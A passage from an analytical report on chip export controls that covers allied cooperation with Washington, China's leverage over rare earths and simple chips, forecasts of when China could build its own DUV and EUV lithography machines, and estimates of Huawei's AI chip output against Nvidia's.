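Supporters of the bill can reply that consultation has had years to work, and they are right that Chinese fabs kept buying machines throughout. But they are asking the Netherlands to give up business, and a government that complies only under threat has little incentive to enforce the rules strictly or to keep them once the threat passes. The bill could bring the allies' policies closer together in 2027 but weaken their cooperation by 2035.

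### Japan and South Korea

Japanese toolmakers such as Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon could lose Chinese sales too. Tokyo Electron competes directly with America's Lam Research and Applied Materials, so Japanese officials have reason to suspect that a "level playing field" would also benefit American companies. Japan's government has been much quieter than the Dutch government, perhaps because it worries more about China and depends on American troops for its defence.

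South Korea has more to lose inside China. Samsung makes a large share of its flash memory in Xi'an, and SK hynix makes a large share of its DRAM in Wuxi. Both plants need American tools and parts. In 2023 Washington gave the two companies open-ended permission to import them, then cancelled it in August 2025 and moved to annual approvals, so Seoul now has to renew permission it thought it had settled. The MATCH Act's exemption for existing foreign plants would spare these factories from the act's harshest restrictions, but it would not make the annual approvals more secure.

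The allies have also used chokepoints against one another. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three materials for chips and displays, including photoresist and very pure hydrogen fluoride. Japan cited security concerns. Chip production in South Korea never stopped, but Korean companies rushed to find other suppliers, and the restrictions lasted until 2023. The episode is some of the best evidence that the allies act as separate powers, because neither government's alliance with Washington prevented the restrictions. It also shows why a quarrel between allies need not break the supply chain, since Japanese suppliers wanted to keep their customers and Tokyo kept approving shipments.

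Rivalry between companies adds to this. In December 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged Tokyo Electron's local subsidiary in a case over trade secrets from TSMC's 2 nm process.

### Tariffs and subsidies

Washington has also threatened to tax its allies' chips. In January 2026 it put a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI chips, exempted those bound for American data centres, and left open the possibility of a wider tariff later. The EU negotiated a ceiling of 15%, Japan a promise that no one would get a lower rate, and South Korea terms that were in effect no worse than Taiwan's. These four separate deals show that the allies have no joint trade policy on chips. The tariffs are also meant to draw factories to the United States, including TSMC's, so Washington is competing for them with the governments whose help it wants against China.

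Every major ally is subsidising plants of its own:

- **United States.** The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for manufacturing, on top of tax credits. In 2025 the government also took a stake of about 10% in Intel.
- **European Union.** The European Chips Act of 2023 aims for 20% of world chip production by 2030, with €43 billion of public and private money. The EU's own auditors expected it to reach only 11.7%. Intel has cancelled its planned fab in Magdeburg, and TSMC's joint venture in Dresden will make chips at 12 nm and above, mainly for cars and industry.
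- **Japan.** Tokyo is paying for much of Rapidus, which plans to make 2 nm chips in volume from 2027 using technology from IBM and EUV machines from ASML.
- **South Korea.** Seoul relies mostly on tax credits, which help Samsung and SK hynix expand at home.

These plans would spread fabs across more countries without giving any of them a complete supply chain. Rapidus would make Japan less dependent on TSMC but would still need ASML's lithography machines. Europe's plans do even less for AI, since a car-chip fab in Dresden cannot replace a 3 nm fab in Taiwan. Subsidies could eventually make it easier for one ally to ignore another in fabrication, but they will change little in lithography.

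### Could the allies do without China?

The allies' unity also depends on what China could withhold from them. China refines around 90% of the world's rare earths and produces nearly all primary gallium and more than half of all germanium. Chipmaking uses small amounts of many such materials. Rare-earth magnets move the wafer inside a lithography machine, yttrium coatings protect etching chambers, and germanium goes into some transistors. Gallium matters more for radio and power chips, and for lasers that carry data between servers, than for AI processors.

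Beijing has restricted these materials several times, with varied results:

| Date | Restriction | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Rare-earth shipments to Japan stopped during a dispute over islands | Japan financed an Australian supplier and cut China's share of its imports from about 90% to 60% |
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | Exports almost stopped for a month, then resumed at higher prices |
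| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | Some supplies arrived through third countries. Beijing suspended the ban for a year in November 2025 |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and magnets made from them | Some car factories paused, and Washington negotiated |
| October 2025 | Wider rare-earth rules that reached goods made abroad | Beijing suspended them for a year in November 2025, before most had taken effect |

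The April 2025 episode worked best for Beijing. Washington stopped sales of chip-design software to China in late May, then lifted the ban in early July as part of a deal to resume rare-earth shipments. The allies had no vote on that deal. If Washington can trade away its own controls to relieve American carmakers, other governments may reasonably wonder how long the controls it demands of them will last.

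China's rules of October 2025 copied the American method by requiring a Chinese licence for some foreign goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. They also called for case-by-case review when the buyer made logic chips at 14 nm or below. Strict enforcement could have given Beijing a say over ASML's machines and TSMC's fabs.

Older chips and packaging give China a different kind of leverage. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes very simple chips. Beijing then blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packaged most of the company's products. Within weeks carmakers ran short of the chips, which cost a few cents each, and Honda stopped production in Mexico. In November Beijing allowed exports for civilian use again, and the Dutch government suspended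 its order. AI servers also contain many cheap power chips and circuit boards, and China makes around half the world's circuit boards, so a broad cut-off of these parts could delay servers even if every processor were ready.

Still, most of these gaps would be easier to close than the one China faces in lithography. World gallium output is under a thousand tonnes a year, and alumina refineries outside China could extract more of the metal. The American, Australian and Japanese governments are backing a plant in Western Australia that is meant to supply about a tenth of world demand. Companies can stockpile metals for years, and many countries can package simple chips. Rare earths would take longer, because separation plants are slow to build and China can cut prices until new ones fail.

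The allies could therefore probably make advanced chips without China after a few costly years, if they used that time to build alternatives to Chinese supplies, but it would be hard in 2027. Beijing can best use this leverage to divide them, by punishing one government while supplying the others. It restricted exports to Japan alone in 2010, and in the Nexperia case it was able to hurt carmakers in several countries to put pressure on the Dutch government.

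### What the allies do when it costs them

Licensing decisions are better evidence than declarations, which are easy to sign. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used a committee in Paris, CoCom, to decide what members could sell to the Soviet bloc. Any member could block another's request for an exception. No similar committee exists for chips today. Each government decides alone which goods to control and which licences to grant, usually after talking to Washington. On this evidence, the allies are far less organised than they were in 1980, although they have kept EUV machines out of China without such a committee.

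CoCom also shows that companies can evade a formal bloc's controls. In the 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. Japan's response mattered because the government prosecuted people at one of its own country's companies and tightened its laws. Some recent actions look comparable. In 2025 the American design-software company Cadence pleaded guilty and agreed to pay about $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university, and Taiwan began to require licences for exports to Huawei and SMIC. Taiwan's decision is especially useful evidence because it put into Taiwanese law what TSMC had previously done under American pressure.

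On finished chips, the allies go along with Washington when it loosens its rules as well as when it tightens them. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a better chip than the ones allowed before, and Washington still permits such sales case by case, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. No ally tried to stop the H200 sales, although TSMC makes the processor and the memory comes largely from South Korea. The Netherlands and Japan did, however, keep their own controls on chipmaking tools after Washington relaxed its rule on chips.

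The H200 sales make the MATCH Act harder to defend to the Dutch government, since Washington is asking ASML to give up Chinese customers while letting Nvidia keep some of its own. The defence bill would reduce that inconsistency by barring Nvidia from selling its newer Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats had already pressed Trump over chip exports when he met Xi Jinping in September.

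If the MATCH Act passes, the Dutch response will show whether the allies' unity on EUV is spreading to other tools. The Dutch government might adopt matching controls under its own law, or it might refuse while ASML stops selling for fear of American penalties. Chinese fabs would lose the machines either way, so both cases would pass the joint-decision test. But if the government refused, ASML would comply only as long as it needed American parts and customers, and the government would have a new reason to reduce that need.

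## When China could make its own lithography machines

If ASML could no longer sell or service machines in China, Chinese fabs would need domestic replacements. When they will get them is the biggest uncertainty in most forecasts of a complete Chinese supply chain. Immersion DUV machines would let China expand its production of 7 nm chips, and EUV machines would let it move to 5 nm and below. China's programmes to build both types advanced in 2025 and 2026, but most of what outsiders know about them comes from anonymous sources.

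### The home-grown immersion machines

In July 2026 the news site The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started building immersion DUV machines, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. Reuters, citing one unnamed person, soon identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. That person also said the machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026).

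Public records confirm only basic facts about Aishengna. It was founded in August 2023, has registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) and is owned by two state-owned shareholders. It shares an address with Yuliangsheng, a lithography start-up. Aishengna has reportedly absorbed Yuliangsheng's engineers and some from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE). It has no website and has disclosed nothing about its operations.

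Reports also disagree about the number of machines. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had already delivered its first five. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) cites a September Financial Times report that gave a target of 12 by the end of the year, but for Yuliangsheng rather than Aishengna. Even 12 would be less than a tenth of the roughly 130 immersion machines ASML supplies in a typical year.

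The machine reportedly prints 28 nm-class features in one exposure and can reach 7 nm, or in theory 5 nm, with several exposures. James points out that nobody has published its speed or its overlay, which is how accurately each pattern lines up with the one before. ASML's best immersion machine processes 330 wafers an hour with an overlay of 2.5 nm.

Reports also differ on what the fabs are doing with the machines. TrendForce's summary of the Financial Times article says engineers are testing them on simpler chips. Techzine's *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative*, summarising the same article, says SMIC is using multiple exposures to make 7 nm-level chips. SMIC may be doing both, but neither account gives a yield. JP Morgan analysts wrote that high-volume manufacturing depends on "yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs", and no outsider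 has seen those figures.

The machines also depend on foreign parts. Yuliangsheng reportedly uses projection lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The lenses may have come through the second-hand market, which can supply enough for a few machines but not for a whole industry. Some prototypes also have foreign light sources. James reports that many critical parts come from Japan and that supplier delays have held 2026 output to about five machines.

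Huawei is trying to close these gaps. Its investment arm, Habo, has put money into Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which makes precision optics, and Beijing RSLaser, which makes light sources. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Bernstein analyst who described Huawei as having "a project management role" in the DUV effort. China's chip executives had asked for such an integrator in March, and Huawei has the money and influence over fabs to be one.

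In the best-documented recent order, SMEE won a government contract in December 2025, worth about 110 million yuan ($16 million), for a much simpler machine with a resolution of 110 nm. SMEE has been promising a 28 nm immersion machine since 2023, when a shareholder announced its success online and then deleted the post. The company reportedly said in 2026 that this machine was in the last stage of customer trials.

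### The EUV prototype

Most of what outsiders know about China's EUV machine comes from Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Two people with knowledge of the project said a team in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory had completed a prototype in early 2025. It fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but had not made a working chip by the time of the report. In August 2026, James still knew of no wafer it had exposed.

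The team built the prototype partly from components of older ASML machines. It bought other parts second-hand from ASML's suppliers, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the real buyer, and used export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. The government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

Optics are the main weakness. A state institute in Changchun got the prototype working by feeding EUV light into its optical system, but the optics still need a lot of refinement. A single Zeiss mirror takes months to make. Even ASML can't get Zeiss optics as fast as it would like, and it expects to build only about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, as Tom's Hardware reports. If Zeiss struggles to expand production after decades of practice, a Chinese supplier that had made one good set of mirrors would still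 be a long way from supplying mirrors for many machines.

Huawei and the Chinese government did not answer Reuters' questions, so the reported prototype remains unconfirmed. The report is still more credible than most Chinese lithography news. CSIS explains that Chinese local governments, universities and companies gain funding and recognition by announcing breakthroughs, whereas this project was secret and Reuters' sources described its faults as well as its progress. In March 2025, TrendForce (2025) relayed earlier rumours that EUV trial production would begin that year and volume production in 2026, but no primary source ever confirmed either claim.

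### Fifteen watts of light

In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a start-up that came out of a Tsinghua University laboratory, publicly showed an EUV light source with an output of more than 15 watts, but it has not built a complete lithography machine. The company says that 90% of the light source's components are Chinese and that it needs another three to five years to commercialise the source, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*.

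ASML's NXE:3800E has a source of more than 500 watts, according to Hummler, an ASML engineer who worked on it. Langdao Silex's 15-watt source has about 3% of that power. Each mirror absorbs roughly 30% of the EUV light that reaches it, so about 2% is left after 11 reflections (0.7¹¹). A 500-watt source therefore delivers about 10 watts to the wafer, and a 15-watt source about 0.3. With the same optics and photoresist, each exposure would take more than 30 times as long with Langdao Silex's source.

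China's 15-watt EUV light source is weak even by the standards of 2015. That year, the Japanese company Gigaphoton said that people widely believed mass production would need 140 watts, and its own prototype had just reached that level while running half the time (*EUV bet settled as source powers climb*, 2015). The first products made with EUV went on sale four years later, and they relied on ASML's light source rather than Gigaphoton's. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names long-term stability as a major hurdle alongside power.

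Other Chinese groups report better figures. A team at Harbin Institute of Technology has reached around 100 watts with a source driven partly by an electric discharge. Lin Nan, who once led ASML's work on light sources, has one that converts 3.42% of its laser's energy into EUV light, compared with the roughly 5.5% a commercial machine needs. These results are hard to compare because the power figures depend on where a team measures the light and how long the source can keep running. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Hanyang University professor Ahn Jin-ho says a South Korean company could also truthfully announce an EUV source and a printed pattern, but that this would mean little for commercial production.

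Some researchers hope to replace ASML's tin-droplet light source with a particle accelerator. Tsinghua University is working on one that would produce EUV light from tightly bunched electrons in a ring 100 to 150 metres around. In the United States, the start-up xLight plans a different accelerator-based source, with preliminary federal funding, and expects a working prototype by 2028. Either might supply far more light, but the machine would still need mirrors, masks and photoresist, and a brighter source would not fix the Shenzhen prototype's optics.

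In 2025 Hangzhou's city government promoted an electron-beam machine that needs neither EUV light nor a mask. Like the electron-beam machines that Nikon gave up on, it is far too slow to make AI chips in volume.

### A forecast from ASML's history

The most detailed public forecast is by Low, Turner and Dean, published by AI Futures Project in June 2026. They forecast when large-scale commercial chipmaking will use Chinese immersion DUV machines at 7 nm, and when it will use Chinese EUV machines at 5 nm or below. They take their base rate from how long the same progress took with ASML's machines.

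The estimates of when China could make its own lithography machines come from two methods, each of which gives an early and a late date. The industry-level method counts the years between the start of a technology and its commercial use worldwide, then adds them to the year China started. The product-level method starts from the old ASML machine most like China's best current one and assumes that China will take as long to progress from there as ASML and its customers did.

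| Milestone and method | How long it took before | Chinese starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm DUV, industry, early | 1988 (first DUV research machine) to 2018 (TSMC's 7 nm production): 30 years | 2002, SMEE founded | 2032 |
| 7 nm DUV, industry, late | 1991 (ASML's first DUV machine) to 2018: 27 years | 2011, SMEE's first similar machine | 2038 |
| 7 nm DUV, product, early | 2007 to 2015 (ASML's 7 nm-capable model): 8 years | 2025, Yuliangsheng's prototype | 2033 |
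| 7 nm DUV, product, late | 2007 to 2018: 11 years | 2025 | 2036 |
| 5 nm EUV, industry, early | 1997 (EUV LLC formed) to 2020 (TSMC's 5 nm production): 23 years | 2015, Made in China 2025 | 2038 |
| 5 nm EUV, industry, late | The same 23 years | 2021, Huawei and others step up | 2044 |
| 5 nm EUV, product, early | 2008 (demonstration machine) to 2020: 12 years | 2025, Shenzhen prototype | 2037 |
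| 5 nm EUV, product, late | 2006 (demonstration machine) to 2020: 14 years | 2025 | 2039 |

The midpoint for DUV is about 2035 by both methods. For EUV, it is 2041 by one method and 2038 by the other. AI Futures Project presents these dates as starting points to adjust in light of other evidence, and says that forecasting either milestone for the 2020s requires a strong justification.

### How far one company's history can be trusted

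The ranges understate the uncertainty. They account for doubt about which years to count from, but not about whether China will take as long as ASML did, and one company's history can't show how much development times vary. The product-level dates for EUV would be 2033 to 2034 if China took two-thirds as long as ASML did from the demonstration stage, and 2043 to 2046 if it took one and a half times as long. ASML is also the only company that has succeeded in developing EUV machines. Nikon and Canon tried and gave up, so an estimate based on ASML alone leaves out the possibility of failure.

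Thirty years passed between the first DUV research machine and 7 nm production, partly because the whole chip industry moved down one node at a time. For most of that period, nobody had a 7 nm process to run. SMIC already has one, which it developed on ASML's machines, so China could get from a research machine to 7 nm production faster. This matters much less for EUV, because chipmakers spent years waiting for an EUV machine that worked well enough.

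SMEE may also be a poor stand-in for Chinese industry as a whole. It built a prototype 90 nm machine in 2011 but has had no commercial success with it. Yuliangsheng, founded in 2022, apparently had a 28 nm prototype within about three years. It had former Huawei engineers, foreign parts and a customer afraid of losing access to ASML, and SMEE had little of this for most of its history. The product-level method is better for DUV because it starts from the machine China has now, though it depends on press reports about what that machine can do.

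### Hired engineers, stolen designs and state money

Chinese engineers can skip ASML's false starts, such as trying xenon as the fuel for its light source before settling on tin. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer now at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that a Chinese EUV light source was "technically feasible" and only a matter of time.

China has also recruited people who have done this work before. Since 2019 it has offered semiconductor experts abroad signing bonuses that start at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Reuters' sources said that former ASML employees made the Shenzhen prototype possible, and that some worked there under false names. ASML can do little to stop this, because European privacy law limits how far it can track people who leave, and confidentiality agreements are hard to enforce in China. Hiring from foreign rivals has already worked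 for SMIC. Its co-chief executive, Liang Mong Song, came from TSMC and Samsung and brought engineers who helped make SMIC a global competitor. Hiring from ASML has probably saved China more time on the light source than on the mirrors, because Zeiss makes the mirrors.

Theft could supply much of the written knowledge. AI Futures Project says Chinese hackers have broken into ASML and related institutions several times, and expects that a determined effort by the Chinese state would outmatch ASML. Courts offer little protection afterwards. ASML won an $845 million judgment over trade secrets in 2019, but the defendant filed for bankruptcy and carried on in Beijing with government support, according to court documents cited by Reuters.

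China can also learn from machines it owns. It imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. In the EUV project, about 100 recent graduates take apart and rebuild lithography components while cameras record each desk, and they earn a bonus when they successfully reassemble a part. This may teach them some of what technical drawings leave out.

Money is less of a constraint for China than it was for ASML, whose suppliers needed a business case before they would invest. Lithography is an explicit target of the Big Fund's third round. The market is also larger, since Chinese fabs making AI chips might want more than 100 machines a year, while ASML's first EUV customers bought tens a year, mainly for phone chips.

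These advantages should help most in the early stages. ASML needed two to four years to get from its demonstration machines to a full prototype in 2010, and TSMC began 5 nm production ten years later. If China halved the first stage and shortened the second by a fifth, the total would be nine to ten years, which points to production in 2034 or 2035.

### Weak suppliers and reluctant fabs

Zeiss and Trumpf were leaders in optics and lasers before ASML needed them for EUV, whereas many of China's component makers grew out of university and state research and have much less experience of commercial production. China also lags in materials used with the machines, such as photoresist. AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the photoresist for the main kinds of DUV machine, and says they have barely begun research on EUV resist.

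Toolmakers also need fabs that will let them experiment. A TSMC director described the company's EUV engineers and ASML's as "one team". China's fabs have usually avoided domestic lithography machines, and in 2023 a Chinese executive told the Financial Times that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine". SMIC, however, has now bought and tested Yuliangsheng's machines, though it still relies on ASML's for production.

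Fabs are also upgrading the stages, optics and sensors of their older ASML machines through unofficial channels, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*. Each improvement makes it less urgent to risk wafers on a domestic machine. A servicing ban like the one in the MATCH Act would make these upgrades harder and give fabs a stronger reason to work with Aishengna. Frank Rohmund, who runs Zeiss's semiconductor business, said that wider DUV controls would only speed up Chinese innovation. Zeiss earns money when ASML sells machines, but China's progress in etching gives his view some support.

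Even willing Chinese fabs may be less useful partners than TSMC, Intel and Samsung were. When a wafer fails, engineers must work out whether the lithography machine or another step caused the fault, which is harder for a less experienced team. Low yields also leave fewer good wafers to learn from. At 5 nm and below, Chinese fabs will lack some of the best foreign etching and inspection tools, so they may struggle to test an EUV machine properly even if they have one. These problems are smaller at 7 nm because SMIC has run that process for years.

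### What better AI could change

ASML developed EUV without much help from AI. In June, AI Futures Project noted that coding agents could already help with the millions of lines of software in an EUV machine, and with the programs that adjust a circuit pattern so that it prints correctly. It suggested that better simulations could later replace some physical experiments and automated laboratories could run others faster. It called the size of AI's effect a large source of uncertainty.

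AI models have improved greatly since then, especially at long programming tasks and mathematics. This makes faster progress in software, optical design and plasma simulation more likely, and should move the whole forecast somewhat earlier. Better models help less with the physical work, because a mirror still takes months to make and a fab still has to run a light source for months to learn whether it lasts that long.

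The date depends mostly on how much of the work AI can speed up. Suppose 12 years of work on EUV remain at the end of 2026. If AI made a quarter of that work five times faster and left the rest unchanged, the total would fall to 9.6 years and the date would be 2036. If AI made half of the work five times faster, the total would fall to 7.2 years and the date would be early 2034. These shares are illustrative, not estimates. The calculation also assumes that tasks are done one after another. If software and optics are developed at the same time and optics takes longer, speeding up software saves no time.

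AI could matter more if it designed a light source or mirror process that was easier to manufacture, or if it helped hackers obtain the designs that ASML and Zeiss have protected so far. There is no public evidence of either in China's lithography programmes. ASML can use the same AI to improve its own machines, but that doesn't change when China reaches a fixed node such as 5 nm.

### Whether the July news already contradicts the forecast

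Some journalists thought that it did. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), published the day after the first report, pointed out that the forecast was barely a month old when China began building DUV machines. The headline misstates the forecast, which gave the mid-2030s as the central date and 2032 as the earliest. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, used a headline that presented 2038, the latest date in the range, as the date of the first viable machine.

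AI Futures Project already knew in June that Yuliangsheng had a prototype and hoped to start mass production as early as 2027. The group considered the prototype comparable to ASML's 2007 machines and expected a Chinese machine in 2027 to resemble the NXT:1950i, which ASML shipped in 2009. Twenty such machines in 2027 would roughly fit that timeline.

The Financial Times, however, compared the machine that SMIC was testing in 2025 with the NXT:1950i itself. If that comparison is right, China was two years further along than the forecast assumed, and the product-level range for DUV moves from 2033–2036 to 2031–2034. The change is modest, and no published measurements support the comparison.

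The planned numbers are also small. If Aishengna built five machines in 2026 and 20 each year after that, it would take until 2035 to match the roughly 180 that China imported between 2021 and 2024. Output would probably grow, but Chinese machines may also be slower than ASML's. However, AI Futures Project never says how many machines count as "large-scale" use, so 2030 is possible if one fab making 7 nm chips on 20 Chinese machines is enough.

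James suggests watching for production wafers from an Aishengna machine with published speed and yield, deliveries close to the 20 planned for 2027, and a first wafer from the EUV prototype before 2028. The first would be the strongest reason to move the DUV forecast earlier. More machines alone would be weak evidence that they can make 7 nm chips.

The DUV dates look somewhat too late, both because of the July news and because the industry-level method counts the chip industry's slow progress to 7 nm. The early 2030s seem more likely than the late 2030s. The news is much weaker evidence about EUV, because China's most serious known problem there is a kind of mirror that immersion machines don't use.

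### What the other estimates mean

The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* reports that the bank UBS looked at patents for light sources and lasers and concluded that China was about where ASML stood in 2004, some 15 years before ASML mass-produced EUV machines. Rohmund's estimate comes from an interview summarised by Kwon (2026), of the South Korean news site iNews24, and the estimate by ASML's chief executive comes from Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*. AI Futures Project relays the prediction by Dylan Patel, who heads SemiAnalysis. The table converts periods into calendar years and adds the forecasts already discussed.

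| Who and when | What would exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| UBS, September 2026 | Immersion DUV machines in high-volume manufacturing | 2028–2031 |
| UBS, September 2026 | A viable alternative to ASML's EUV machines | After 2036 |
| Christophe Fouquet, ASML, 2024 | No particular machine; China's general lag without EUV | 10–15 years behind the West |
| Frank Rohmund, Zeiss, September 2026 | An EUV machine developed in China | About 2041 |
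| Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | Fully domestic DUV machines | By 2030 |
| Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | "Pre-commercial" EUV machines | By 2030 |
| People close to the Shenzhen project, December 2025 | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2030, against an official goal of 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | 7 nm-capable DUV machines in large-scale use | 2032–2038 |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | EUV machines in large-scale use at 5 nm or below | 2037–2044 |

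Fouquet's figure describes how far the ban on EUV would leave China behind, though it is often quoted as a date for a Chinese EUV machine. A country can stay 10 to 15 years behind indefinitely if the leaders keep advancing. The wording of crowd forecasts can also mislead, since a question about a "fully functional" machine could resolve on a single prototype.

The EUV estimates are closer than they appear. Patel and the people in Shenzhen expect something like a working prototype by 2030. ASML had a full prototype in 2010, ten years before TSMC's 5 nm production. If China took as long to go from a 2030 prototype to production, it would get there in 2040, which is close to Rohmund's date and within the AI Futures Project's range.

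The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems because they aren't independent. UBS and AI Futures Project both compare China's progress with ASML's timeline. Rohmund called a suggested figure of 15 years, probably UBS's, a "reasonable assumption" but added that China's real progress was hard to judge. If ASML's history is a bad guide, most of these forecasts will be wrong in the same direction.

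UBS and AI Futures Project disagree about DUV, since UBS's latest date is before AI Futures Project's earliest. Both could still be right if, in 2031, Chinese fabs were using many domestic machines for 28 nm chips but few for 7 nm. Even then, Patel's forecast could be wrong if the machines needed Japanese components, because it is for fully domestic machines.

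## How many AI chips China can make, and how good they are

If China completes a supply chain for 7 nm chips in the early 2030s, its chips could still be too few or too weak to match the allied countries' output. Its current output, made largely with imported machines, gives an early indication of both problems. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. Huawei's total is about a quarter of Nvidia's by number, but less than 4% by computing power.

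### Counting computing power

A company's output of computing power is the number of chips it finishes multiplied by the performance of each. The number depends on which part runs out first:

finished chips = the smallest of (chips' worth of processors, chips' worth of HBM, packaging capacity)

In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) gave an extreme example of memory limiting chip production. They thought Chinese fabs could supply the processors for more than 5 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips in 2026. But they expected China to make only about 2 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and each 910C needs eight. China's own memory would therefore be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 chips.

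Performance is harder to compare because chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers. Epoch AI converts each chip's speed at 8-bit arithmetic into "H100-equivalents", named after an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022.

### Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Nvidia's B300

The Ascend 950DT is Huawei's best chip for 2026, and the B300 is one of the chips Nvidia is selling in large numbers. The table uses Epoch AI's figures, and the Huawei price is a guess. A petaflop is a million billion operations a second.

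| | Ascend 950DT | B300 | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit arithmetic (petaflops) | 2 | 13.5 | 6.75 times |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 4 | 8 | 2 times |
| Approximate price | $20,000 | $40,000 | |
| 4-bit teraflops per dollar | 0.10 | 0.34 | 3.4 times |
| Bandwidth per dollar (gigabytes a second) | 0.2 | 0.2 | None |

Nvidia's lead over Huawei is much smaller in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic. Bandwidth matters most when a model is generating output, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly. Huawei's chip is therefore more competitive for running models than for training them. At 8-bit arithmetic, it is only about half as fast as the H100.

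Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 AI chip output at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million, about 26 times as much. Nvidia makes nearly four times as many chips, and each is on average between six and seven times as powerful. An average Nvidia chip is worth about 3.9 H100s, compared with about 0.6 for Huawei.

Huawei's software probably makes the real gap wider. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

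Huawei plans to follow its 384-chip system with a "SuperPoD" of 8,192 chips at the end of 2026. Each chip in Nvidia's 72-chip rack can send data to any other at full speed, but in the SuperPoD, data going to a distant chip passes through shared links that can become congested. Huawei hasn't published the measurements that would show how much this matters.

### Where Huawei gets its memory

Huawei's 1.5 million chips use several kinds of memory, much of it foreign. The last column below uses Epoch AI's conversion, in which an Ascend 950 of either type counts as about half an H100 and the older 910C as about four-fifths of one.

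| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

More than 40% of the computing power depends on foreign HBM, most of which comes from a stockpile that Huawei will probably use up this year. Patel and colleagues estimate that China acquired 13 million stacks before the American controls took full effect. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of the controls in December 2024 and the deadline.

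Huawei had a similar stockpile of processors. It got more than 2.9 million from TSMC by ordering through a front company, in violation of export controls. Its output in 2024 and 2025 is therefore a poor guide to what China could make alone.

Huawei is adapting by using slower memory in its 950PR. This memory is good enough for the first stage of answering a prompt, when the model reads the text and needs more arithmetic than bandwidth. Patel and colleagues had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for leading language models, and they expected Huawei to make fewer than a million chips in 2026 unless it got more foreign HBM. Half of Huawei's chips this year use the slower memory. Their forecast of 250,000 to 300,000 chips with Chinese HBM is close to Epoch AI's 240,000, but the two estimates are not fully independent because Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis's figures for Chinese memory production.

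### What China could make with its own HBM

Epoch AI also calculated how many chips Huawei could produce through 2028 using only Chinese HBM. It started with the number of wafers that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is likely to use for HBM, and allowed five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. It assumed Huawei would get 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese designers compete for it, and added 10% to that amount for HBM from a smaller maker, XMC. It then divided the total by the memory in each chip to get the number of chips. It did the same calculation for Nvidia using about half of the world's HBM.

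By this method, Huawei would make just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 and Nvidia nearly 100 million. Huawei's output would be about half a percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2028. The gap has two parts:

- **2026:** Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Multiplied together, these make a gap of about 200 times.
- **2028:** Nvidia has only 11 times as much usable HBM but gets about 9 times as much from each gigabyte. The gap is then about 100 times.

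More Chinese HBM will help a lot, but Huawei will then need better processors. To test this, Epoch AI supposed that Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as China could supply. The smuggled HBM would cost more than $40 billion, and Huawei would still reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, with 18 times as many wafers going to HBM as at the end of 2026, Huawei would make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents. That is a lot of computing power by today's standards, but less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

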